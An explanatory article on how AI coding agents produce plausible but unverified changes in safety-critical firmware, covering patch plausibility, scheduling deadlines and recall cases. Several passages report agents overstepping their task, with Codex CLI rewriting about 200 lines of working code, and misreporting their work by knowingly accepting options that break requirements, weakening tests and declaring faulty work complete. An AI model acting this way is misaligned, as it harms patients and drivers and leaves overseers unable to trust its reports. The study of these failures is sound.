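# Unverified but plausible code changes by AI agents in safety-critical software

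## Safety-critical software and what it means to verify a change

Safety-critical software can injure or kill people or cause serious damage if it fails. It runs in car brakes, aircraft flight controls, insulin pumps and chemical plants. Much of it is firmware, which runs on a device's own processor, reads its sensors and controls its actuators (the motors, valves and heaters that act on the physical world). For decades people wrote and changed this software by hand. They now share the work with coding agents, AI models that edit files, run builds and tests, read the results and determine when the task is finished.

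An agent's change can compile, pass every test in the project and read well to an experienced engineer, yet break a requirement that appears nowhere in the code. A change is plausible if it looks right and passes the available checks, whether or not it is correct. It is unverified until a person or tool checks it against the constraints of the system it will run in. Plausible changes often go unverified because reviewers see no reason to check them further.

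### Why safety belongs to the whole system

Code causes harm only through a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to injury, death or serious damage. For example, a pump might deliver insulin to a person whose blood sugar is already low. Whether a line of code produces a hazard depends on the hardware, the other software, the physical process and the people around it.

A recall of 4.38 million Ford trucks, vans and SUVs in February 2026 illustrates this. Ford reported the fault to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V104* (2026). The software in the module that controls a trailer's lights and brakes had a race condition, an error whose outcome depends on which of two events happens first. If the events happen in the wrong order at power-up, the module runs but cannot communicate with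 the vehicle. An attached trailer then loses its brake lights and turn signals and, with one version of the module, its brakes.

Ford's review group closed the case in November 2025, partly because the vehicle is stationary when the fault appears and the driver gets a warning on the instrument panel. The regulator disagreed about the lighting rules and about how much trailer lights matter, and the group reopened the case in January. The code was the same both times, and the judgment depended on the trailer, the driver and the traffic behind.

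### One control loop

An insulin pump with automatic dosing is a simple example of how such software works. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends a reading every few minutes. Firmware uses the reading to predict future glucose levels and compute a dose. A motor, the actuator, pushes that much insulin into the body. Over the following hours the insulin lowers the glucose level, the sensor measures the drop, and the firmware responds to the new readings.

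This is a control loop, in which each output changes the next input, so an error in one calculation can affect later ones. If the firmware commands too large a dose, it can stop further insulin but cannot remove what the motor has already delivered.

The loop works only if the software respects its system constraints, the requirements that hardware, other software or the physical process impose on it. Three kinds matter most here:

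- A deadline is the time by which a task must finish for the system to behave safely. An insulin pump has minutes to spare, while the controller of an electric motor may have well under a millisecond.
- An interface is the agreed format, unit, range, order and timing of what one component passes to another. A glucose reading of 100 is normal in milligrams per decilitre and a medical emergency in millimoles per litre, and the bare number does not reveal the unit.
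- A calibration parameter is a number that engineers set by measurement or tuning for particular hardware. One example is the factor that converts a sensor's electric current into a glucose level, which is right for one sensor design and wrong for another.

Faults in real pumps can depend on such pairings. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, which reproduces US government data, describes a recall of two pump models that Tandem Diabetes Care began in August 2025. The recall covers particular versions of the pump software when paired with one model of glucose sensor. That combination could deliver an unexpected automatic correction dose and so cause dangerously low blood sugar.

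### Verification and validation

Engineers ask separately whether software meets its specification and whether the specification is right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes verification from validation in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Verification gives objective evidence that the output of a development phase meets all the requirements specified for that phase. This evidence can come from testing, analysis tools or code inspection. Validation confirms that the "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses", and that the software can meet its requirements consistently. The FDA acknowledges that many textbooks use the two words interchangeably.

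Suppose an insulin pump's specification calls for a correction dose whenever predicted glucose rises above a set level. Code that does exactly this passes verification. But if the engineers tuned the prediction for a faster sensor than the one now in use, the pump will dose at the wrong time. Only validation can expose this problem, because the code matches a specification that no longer fits the device. For this reason, the FDA treats software validation as part of validating the whole device and derives software requirements from system requirements.

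An agent can miss a constraint because the specification omits something the system needs, or because the tests omit something in the specification. When every test passes, the agent has evidence about the inputs in those tests, on the machine that ran them. The FDA warns that a test run without errors may only mean that the testing was superficial, and that even tests that exercise all of a program's code cannot show that all the necessary functions are present. Developers cannot test forever, so the FDA asks for a level of confidence that rises with the hazard.

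### The origin of "plausible patch"

The term "plausible" comes from research on automatic program repair that predates today's language models. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the output of three repair systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Each system started from a program that failed at least one test, altered the code in many ways and accepted a version that passed the whole test suite. Qi and colleagues called a patch plausible if the patched program gave correct outputs for every input in the test suite, and correct only if it eliminated the defect.

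The published results had looked impressive. The re-examination cut them down twice, first to the defects with a plausible patch and then to those with a correct one:

| System | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

The first drop came from weak tests. Some checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal of success, without checking the output. The second drop came mostly from deletion. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to removing functionality, for instance by deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. Removing a buggy feature makes the failing test pass, and the other tests still pass unless one of them checks what the feature was meant to do. Some of these patches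 removed critical checks or introduced new security holes.

Qi and colleagues then built a system, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, which matched or beat all three more elaborate systems. When they reran GenProg with repaired and stronger tests on the defects it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches.

These counts do not apply to current coding agents, which read the surrounding code and write new logic, where the older systems mostly searched at random. The benchmark was also flawed, since 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality, not bugs. But Qi and colleagues also made a point that still applies, which is that a test suite that works well for human developers may be too weak for an automatic system that works with less context. A developer who knows what a feature is for would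 not delete it to satisfy a test, so nobody had needed to write a test that would catch the deletion. Later repair research adopted the distinction between plausible and correct patches, and *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) likewise treats patches that pass all tests as merely plausible.

### Why changes deserve special attention

Agents often modify existing software, and such changes have been a leading source of software defects in medical devices. The FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the software's first production and distribution introduced the defect.

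The figure is old, covers one industry, and is a share of recalls, not a failure rate. Without a count of all the changes that manufacturers made, it cannot show that a changed line is riskier than an original one. But it does show where the defects behind these recalls entered, and the FDA's explanation applies in any decade: "a seemingly small local change may have a significant global system impact". The FDA therefore expects the developer to re-establish the software's validation status after any change, however small. The developer first works out how far the change reaches into the whole system, which is called impact analysis. The developer then runs regression tests, which repeat checks on existing functions, to show that the unchanged but vulnerable parts still work. This advice still stands because a more recent FDA guidance on production and quality-system software replaces only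 part of the 2002 document.

Cars may have the same problem. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics*, an unofficial tally, counts 232 software recalls in 2025 that affected nearly 18 million vehicles. It classes 13.4% as rework, meaning the manufacturer needed more than one attempt to fix the defect. A repair can fail in the same ways as any other change.

### How far AI-written code has reached

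AI-written code already runs in devices of this kind, but the published numbers are rough and come largely from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. RunSafe Security (2025), which sells protection for embedded software (software built into devices), surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany. All work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure, including medical devices, vehicles, industrial control and energy. Among respondents, 83.5% had deployed AI-generated code to production systems, and 93.5% expected to use more within two years.

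Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, which covered the survey in January 2026, reports that the headline number includes people who had deployed AI-generated code only in limited cases. A "yes" could therefore refer to a logging routine as easily as to a dosing algorithm. The respondents' most common use of AI was testing and validation, at 28%, with code generation at 19%. Slightly more respondents had deployed AI-generated code than currently used AI tools (80.5%), which may reflect code from suppliers or a loosely worded question.

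A second vendor, Black Duck, surveyed more than 750 developers for its 2025 report on embedded software and found that 89% of teams used AI coding assistants. Of the quarter of organisations that prohibited them, 75% admitted that their developers used them anyway, so the official record of who wrote the code in those organisations is probably wrong.

The clearest statement from a manufacturer comes from General Motors, whose chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors in 2026 that AI generates nearly 90% of the code its autonomy team writes (Jalopnik, *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated*, 2026). The team is building a driving system that lets the driver look away from the road. GM has begun road tests in California and Michigan and plans to launch the system in 2028. Barra's figure covers everything the team writes, which may well include simulators and internal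 tools that never go into a car.

### The record of incidents

A limited search of recall notices and news up to early December 2026 found no injury or recall that anyone had attributed to AI-written code. The search did not cover accident-report databases. Even a complete search might miss such a case, because recall records do not normally identify who or what wrote the code. Ford's filing with NHTSA gives the cause of the trailer fault, the supplier, the part numbers and a dated chronology, but not the author of the software. The affected vehicles date back to January 2020, before coding agents existed, so a human probably wrote it. FDA recall data, as republished by AI Analytics (2026), has fields for the product, the firm, the reason, the root cause and the date, but none for authorship.

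The manufacturer may not know either, because companies that assemble devices often receive firmware from suppliers without the source code. For such cases, the University of Waterloo thesis *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems* proposes monitoring a processor's power consumption to detect unexpected changes in its firmware.

Trackers of AI incidents can mislead because they mix AI that wrote the code with AI that operates inside the product. The OECD runs one such tracker, with machine-written summaries. Its entry on the trailer recall, *Ford Recalls Over 4 Million Vehicles Due to AI-Controlled Trailer Module Software* (2026), calls the module "AI-controlled", a description with no basis in Ford's filing. Another entry, *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Vehicles Due to AI Braking System Malfunction* (2026), concerns a collision-avoidance system that braked unexpectedly,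 with four crashes and four injuries. It contains nothing about who wrote the defective software.

Surgical navigation raises the same difficulty. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined a device that guides instruments inside patients' heads. The device had been on the market for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. In that time, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured. Such reports cannot establish a cause, and the device's current owner denies any link to the AI. The allegation concerns an algorithm in the product, not whether a person or an AI agent wrote its code.

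Failures are more often attributed to AI code in ordinary software. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, covers a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. The nearest case in firmware involves an AI reviewer and a financial loss. According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), another machine-written summary, the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review its bitcoin wallet's firmware, but the tools missed a critical vulnerability and thieves took more than $100 million. The flaw lay in the interaction between software components, each of which can look sound when read alone.

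## How an agent arrives at a change it has not checked

A coding agent starts with a task and a repository (the project's stored code and files), then repeatedly edits, tests and repairs the code until it decides to stop. At each step it lacks access to some of the system's constraints, and usually nothing in the process shows that they are missing.

### The loop and what it leaves out

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) describes five firmware tasks that follow this loop from start to finish. In the easiest, the agent writes the controller for a pump that fills a tank. A written brief requires the controller to switch the pump on when the level falls below 30, switch it off above 80, and leave it as it is in between. The pump must also switch off if a reading is malformed or if no valid reading has arrived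 for 1,000 milliseconds. The agent writes the firmware and its own tests, runs the code on a simulated processor connected to a simulated tank, and submits the firmware when it judges the work finished.

The researchers put every requirement they graded into the brief. Briefs for real tasks are rarely so complete. The datasheet of a real level sensor gives its settling time and the values that signal a fault, but it may be a PDF in an engineer's folder. The interface document that defines the unit of "30" may belong to another team. An agent that reads only the task and the repository would then see neither document.

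To draft the edit safely, the agent would also need the task schedule, which sets when each piece of code runs on the processor and how long it may take. Without it, the agent can see from the surrounding code what runs, but not whether there is time for an extra calculation.

The agent then gets feedback from the compiler, which checks that the code is well formed; from unit tests, which check single functions, usually on the developer's own computer; and from logs, which record what the program printed. None of these involves the sensor or the motor. To test those, engineers connect the real device to measuring instruments on a bench. *EmbedGym* (2026) notes that firmware may compile and load onto the chip but still fail on the bench.

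During repair, the agent edits until the error message disappears. Suppose a test fails because it expects a filter constant of 0.82 and the code now has 0.9. Only the calibration record shows which number came from measurements on the sensor. Without that record, the agent can make the test pass by changing either number, and it may weaken the check.

The agent then decides whether to stop based on whatever evidence the loop has produced. In the tank task, an agent might test a low level and a high level, see both tests pass, and never test the band in between or the exact timeout. García-Carrasco and colleagues call such results "false greens".

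### Common patterns in place of missing facts

A language model learns to continue text in likely ways, so when a task leaves something open, the model tends to fill the gap with the most common pattern in its training data. This is a particular problem for firmware, because many of its constraints are specific to one device. For example, a developer might ask an agent to make sensor readings more reliable. Ordinary software often retries a failed read a few times, with a short pause between attempts, but in a motor controller those pauses could make the control loop miss its deadline.

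Code to which a model assigns a high probability can be wrong, even when the task is fully stated. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) give the example of a program that should add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. CodeLlama 7B assigned a higher probability to a program that wrongly looked in the odd positions than to a correct one. The model's stated confidence was no higher for the correct program either. CodeLlama 7B is small and old, so the example does not show how often current agents make such mistakes.

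An agent could ask about the gap, but *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that agents struggle to recognise when information is missing, even when asking would improve the result. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies what agents do in this situation. Some ask, some state their assumption, some leave out the part that depends on it, and some treat the assumption as fact. In the last case, a reviewer sees finished code with no sign that one of its numbers was a guess.

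Agents also set aside requirements that the task does state. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes cases where an agent considers an option that meets a requirement and then settles for one that does not. In one task, the agent had to use new data to repair a record's failed fields while preserving the correct ones. It first planned to change only the failed fields, then chose to merge in all the new data, which could overwrite correct fields. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

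Wang and Zhang found four kinds of reason for such choices. The agent reinterprets the requirement, accepts a weaker version of it, sees a conflict with another requirement, or assumes that some situations will not arise. That assumption is especially dangerous in safety-critical software, where many requirements exist only for rare situations such as a stuck sensor.

Self-review helps little here, because the agent still holds the reason that led it to accept the choice. On 113 long programming tasks, three established self-review methods raised one model's success rate from 44% to at most 46%. Wang and Zhang instead cast the agent as an adviser. They told it that the task's maintainers might revise the description, asked where it had decided to depart from the text, and then had it check each departure against the original wording. The success rate rose to 50%, but the gain vanished when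 they asked the same question without the adviser role.

### Instructions that have gone out of date

Some projects supply the missing context in an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The file helps only while it matches the code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026), Xu and Wu tested agents on files that did not match. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one coding convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might ask for messages to be printed to the screen when the code wrote them to a log. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project.

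Without further guidance, 90% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 of its runs, Codex CLI also went far beyond the feature it had to add and rewrote existing, working code to match the file. It removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files in those runs. When Xu and Wu restored and ran the projects' original tests, they failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

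Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent software passes in the instruction file as an instruction and the code as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that malicious text hidden in a file or web page cannot take control of the agent. As a result, the model gives an outdated description in the instruction file priority over the current code.

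Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file reversed the result. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%, neither agent rewrote existing code, and all tests passed in all 160 runs.

However, the code was right in all 40 projects. In firmware, the document is sometimes right and the code wrong, for instance when a supplier has changed a signal and the software team has not yet updated the code. The sentence would then steer the agent towards the fault. The request to report inconsistencies would be useful either way, and both agents followed it in every run. Tests also caught most of the rewrites in this experiment, partly because the rewrites removed names that the tests relied on, but an outdated calibration value might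 not break any test.

### Code and tests that share a mistake

When an agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misreading can appear in both. Suppose the clock on the tank's processor counts microseconds and the agent assumes milliseconds. It writes code that switches the pump off when the count exceeds 1,000, then a test that supplies a count of 1,001 and expects the pump to be off. The test passes, but on the real chip the pump switches off after about one millisecond instead of the intended one second.

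*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models. The researchers collected faulty solutions to short programming exercises and had the models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, detected 25%. Both rates are lower than they would otherwise be because the researchers had excluded the easiest faults. In both cases the tests executed more than 95% of the code's lines on average, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference in detection. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 3% of the tests models wrote from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one.

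Starting a fresh conversation still left three in four faults undetected. A 1986 experiment on human programmers had already cast doubt on whether a different author would solve this. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, examined a method in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the output. The method works best if the versions fail independently, so that they rarely fail on the same input.

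Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on one million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program. Twenty-three of the 27 programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

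If version *i* fails on a fraction *pᵢ* of the inputs and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

Two or more versions should then fail together with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the measured failure rates, that is about 126 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

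About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misconceptions behind. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. The programs had no more than about 1,000 lines each, and the result covers one application.

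Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault appeared across agents and languages. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

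Work on other tasks supports this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

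A second model still helps somewhat. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently.

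### Stopping when the visible checks pass

An agent that has written a passing test has little reason to continue. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied ten agents on chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agents never saw the results.

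The agents completed 51% of the chains on average. They typically declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Later work built on the error, and a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code. When researchers asked models to judge whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, little better than chance. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes similar overconfidence in business software, where an agent treated a successful run of its code as proof that the task was complete.

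Chain completion rose to 59% when agents were told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the code. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke.

Agents also depended on outside checks in the firmware tasks. Across the seven models that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested, agents solved the task in 37 of 105 runs when they had one attempt and no tools for checking their work. With tools to build, run and test the firmware themselves, they solved it in 39. When they were told whether each submission passed and could try again, they solved it in 48, and with details of each failure, in 56. The extra attempts probably account for some of that gain, and weaker models lower the totals. The strongest model, gpt-5.4, solved the task in at least 13 of 15 runs under every condition.

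### How these failures appear in embedded machine learning

The earlier study *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (Morabito and Wu, 2025) shows how such failures can go unnoticed on a small device. Morabito and Wu built a system in which a language model prepared data, converted a trained machine-learning model to run on a microcontroller, and wrote the device's program. The program had to read a colour sensor and use the trained model to classify the readings. To succeed, the code had to compile, run and behave correctly.

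Most failures were easy to notice, such as syntax errors, missing libraries and calls to functions that the device did not support. Others were silent:

- One program compiled and read the colour sensor but never ran the trained model.
- A data-preparation script printed a success message and gave the location of its output file, but had never saved the file. The next stage failed when it tried to load it.

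Some programs also used undefined sensor constants. A compiler catches an undefined name, but it would accept a constant defined with the wrong value for the sensor.

The same instructions succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, depending only on their layout. These rates are out of date. The detailed error analysis used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder, Codestral and Gemma 3, which are all far weaker than the models of late 2026. The system also could not work freely in a repository, as current agents do.

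In García-Carrasco and colleagues' later study, gpt-5.4 succeeded in 14 of 15 runs when it had to rely on its own checks. Its one failure came in the hardest task, a timed sequence of filtering, settling and draining. The code passed the hidden unit tests and failed only when the firmware ran against the simulated process. The smaller gpt-5.4-mini consistently failed a task that combined filling and heating a tank, also after passing the hidden unit tests. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them does not measure progress directly, but they suggest that stronger models have largely stopped making errors that a compiler can catch and still make errors in the device's behaviour.

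### Comparison with a hurried engineer

Many of these mistakes resemble those human programmers make. The students in 1986 and the agents in 2026 worked from the same specification, and both made mistakes with its geometry. The agents did better, with 27 of their 48 accepted programs never failing, compared with 6 of the students' 27. However, the specification has been public for decades, so some models may have seen solutions to it in training. Cuadron and Gupta also found that agents' code, once verified by tests, was nearly as good a base for further work as human code, with success rates on the next request within 4 percentage points of each other. People also settle for good-enough options, and Wang and Zhang took their term for this, "satisficing", from Herbert Simon's work on human decision-making.

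Other evidence suggests that models and human programmers make different errors. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 programs that were written by seven models and either failed to compile or crashed. They found many undeclared variables and missing imports, which a human programmer's editor would normally flag at once. But most of the models were small, and none could use the tools that agents now use to find such errors, so the difference has probably narrowed.

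The rewrites by Codex CLI are harder to match to a human habit. An engineer short of time tends to change too little, and would be unlikely to replace about 200 lines of working code while adding a small feature. Agents and human programmers may also differ in confidence. Knight and Leveson asked the students to estimate how reliable their programs were, and most programs were more reliable than the students thought. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment erred in the other direction, submitting faulty work as complete.

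None of these studies gave the same firmware task to agents and to engineers under time pressure, so the comparison is indirect. The clearest difference is memory. An engineer who added a delay to a motor controller last winter may recall that the motor overheated without it, but an agent in a new conversation has that information only if someone wrote it down where the agent will look.

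## Timing: correct results that arrive too late

It is hard to tell from source code whether a program will meet its deadlines. The code determines what a function computes, but how long it takes also depends on the processor, and when it finishes depends on everything else running on that processor. An edit can therefore leave every result correct but make some of them late, including results from parts of the program that the agent never opened.

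### Tasks, priorities and interrupts

Firmware with deadlines usually consists of tasks, pieces of code that run repeatedly, either at fixed intervals or when an event occurs. A simple processor runs one task at a time. Often, each task has a fixed priority, and a small real-time operating system always runs the highest-priority task that is ready. If a higher-priority task becomes ready, the operating system suspends the current one and resumes it later.

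Interrupts take precedence over all tasks. When a hardware signal arrives, such as one from a sensor with new data, the processor stops what it is doing and runs a short routine called an interrupt handler. *RealEmbedBench* (2026) lists interrupt handlers and real-time operating system interfaces among the code that embedded developers commonly need.

A task's execution time is the processor time it needs for one run, and its worst-case execution time is the most a run can need on the target processor. Its response time, which a deadline limits, is the time from when the task becomes ready to when it finishes, including any waiting. Jitter is the variation between runs in when a task starts or how long it takes. Jitter matters even when the task meets every deadline, because control calculations usually assume evenly spaced readings, and filter constants depend on that spacing.

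### The response-time equation

For tasks with fixed priorities on one processor, engineers can calculate the longest possible response time:

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Σ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ, summed over every task *j* with a higher priority than task *i*

- Rᵢ is the worst-case response time of task *i*.
- Cᵢ is the worst-case execution time of task *i*, and Cⱼ that of task *j*.
- Tⱼ is the period of task *j*, the shortest time between two moments when it becomes ready.
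- ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

The rounded term is the number of times task *j* can run before task *i* finishes. Each run delays task *i* by up to Cⱼ. Task *i* is safe if Rᵢ is no greater than its deadline, Dᵢ.

The unknown Rᵢ appears on both sides, so engineers solve the equation iteratively. They put an estimate into the right-hand side, take the result as the next estimate, and stop when the estimate either stays the same or exceeds the deadline. *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling* (Audsley, Burns and colleagues, 1993) sets out this method and extends it to tasks that share data or start late. The basic equation assumes that tasks do neither, and that each task's deadline is no longer than its period.

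### An edit that costs one millisecond

A simplified brake controller, for example, has three tasks, listed from highest to lowest priority. The monitor checks for faults and must finish within 15 ms.

| Task | Execution time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 1 ms | 5 ms |
| Brake pressure | 3 ms | 12 ms |
| Monitor | 5 ms | 20 ms |

An agent asked to make the wheel-speed readings more robust adds input checks that reject impossible values. The checks take 1 ms, so the wheel-speed task now needs 2 ms. The calculation for the monitor starts from the monitor's execution time of 5 ms. In each line below, the three terms are the time for the monitor, the wheel-speed task and the brake-pressure task.

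| Step | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 1×1 + 1×3 = 9 | 5 + 1×2 + 1×3 = 10 |
| 2 | 5 + 2×1 + 1×3 = 10 | 5 + 2×2 + 1×3 = 12 |
| 3 | 5 + 2×1 + 1×3 = 10 | 5 + 3×2 + 1×3 = 14 |
| 4 | | 5 + 3×2 + 2×3 = 17 |
| 5 | | 5 + 4×2 + 2×3 = 19 |
| 6 | | 5 + 4×2 + 2×3 = 19 |

The monitor's response time rises from 10 ms to 19 ms, 4 ms past its deadline. The extra millisecond delays the monitor long enough for the wheel-speed task to run four times instead of twice, and for the brake-pressure task to run a second time. When the deadline passes, the monitor has run for only 3 of the 5 ms it needs.

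A slightly larger edit can cause a much longer delay. If the checks took a third of a millisecond, the monitor would still finish in 12 ms. If they took slightly longer, the second brake-pressure run would start before the monitor finished, and the monitor's response time would jump to over 16 ms. Audsley and colleagues give a similar case, in which adding two clock ticks to one task delays another by four.

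Unit tests of the edited function cannot reveal this fault, because they only check whether the function rejects impossible values, which it does. Even a timing test of the wheel-speed task on the real processor would pass, because the task finishes in 2 ms and has 5 ms available. The monitor is the task that misses its deadline, and its code has not changed. Checking the processor's load would not help much either, since the load rises from 70% to 90%, which still leaves the processor idle a tenth of the time. A test of the whole system could expose the fault, but the full 19 ms occurs only when all three tasks become ready together and each takes its longest time.

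### Edits that commonly break timing

Adding a log message, one of the most harmless edits in ordinary software, can do serious damage in an interrupt handler. Sending 40 characters over a serial line at 115,200 bits per second takes about 3.5 ms, since each character normally needs ten bits. If the handler waits for the transmission to finish, no task can run in the meantime. A blocking call, which pauses until something else happens, can be worse. If the handler waits for data from a task, the device freezes, because the task cannot run until the handler returns.

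A delay made by counting loop passes can also be wrong while the source looks correct. Suppose a sensor needs a pause of 50 microseconds between two commands, and a programmer found that 1,000 passes of an empty loop produce it. On a faster processor, the same loop ends too soon. An optimising compiler may remove the loop because it computes nothing. An agent that copies the loop to a new board, or changes the compiler settings to speed up another function, can therefore break the pause without changing the loop count.

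A task can get a wrong value from a shared variable when an interrupt arrives halfway through a read or write. A 16-bit processor reads a 32-bit counter in two halves. If the counter stands at 65,535, a task may read the upper half, which is zero, just before an interrupt handler raises the counter to 65,536. The lower half is now zero as well, so the task reads the counter as zero. A unit test will not normally show this, because nothing interrupts the read. *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025) describes such race conditions as a prevalent flaw in firmware written by language models. Abtahi and Azim corrected the flaw with locks, which let only one task at a time use the shared data.

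But locks also cost time, because an urgent task may have to wait for a less urgent one to release the data. Audsley and colleagues account for this with a blocking term, Bᵢ:

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Bᵢ + Σ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

Under the assumed locking rules, Bᵢ is normally the longest time that any lower-priority task can hold a lock that can block task *i*. Suppose the monitor in the original brake controller shares a fault record with the wheel-speed task and holds the lock for 0.5 ms. The wheel-speed task then responds within 1.5 ms. To keep the record consistent, an agent moves another 4 ms of the monitor's existing work inside the lock. No task's execution time increases, but the wheel-speed task may now take 5.5 ms to respond, which is longer than the 5 ms before its next reading is due.

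An edit can also cause a missed deadline by making a task start late. In another example from Audsley and colleagues, a high-priority task needs 3 ticks in every 12, and a low-priority task needs 6 ticks and has a deadline of 10. If the high-priority task always starts promptly, the low-priority task finishes within 9 ticks. But if the high-priority task must first wait up to 4 ticks for a message, one run can start late and the next promptly, close enough together that both delay the low-priority task. The equation accounts for this wait by replacing Rᵢ / Tⱼ with (Rᵢ + Jⱼ) / Tⱼ, where Jⱼ is the longest possible wait. The low-priority task can then take 12 ticks and miss its deadline, even though neither task needs more execution time than before.

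### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Software can also meet its deadlines but calculate time incorrectly. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates the government's work for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's control computer handled time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

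After the radar first detected a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and looked only in that area, the range gate. The prediction needed the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time since start-up in whole tenths of a second, then converted the count to seconds in registers 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. According to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, cutting it to fit the register made each tenth too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, the error was

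100 × 60 × 60 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO puts the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that the same report gives for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres.

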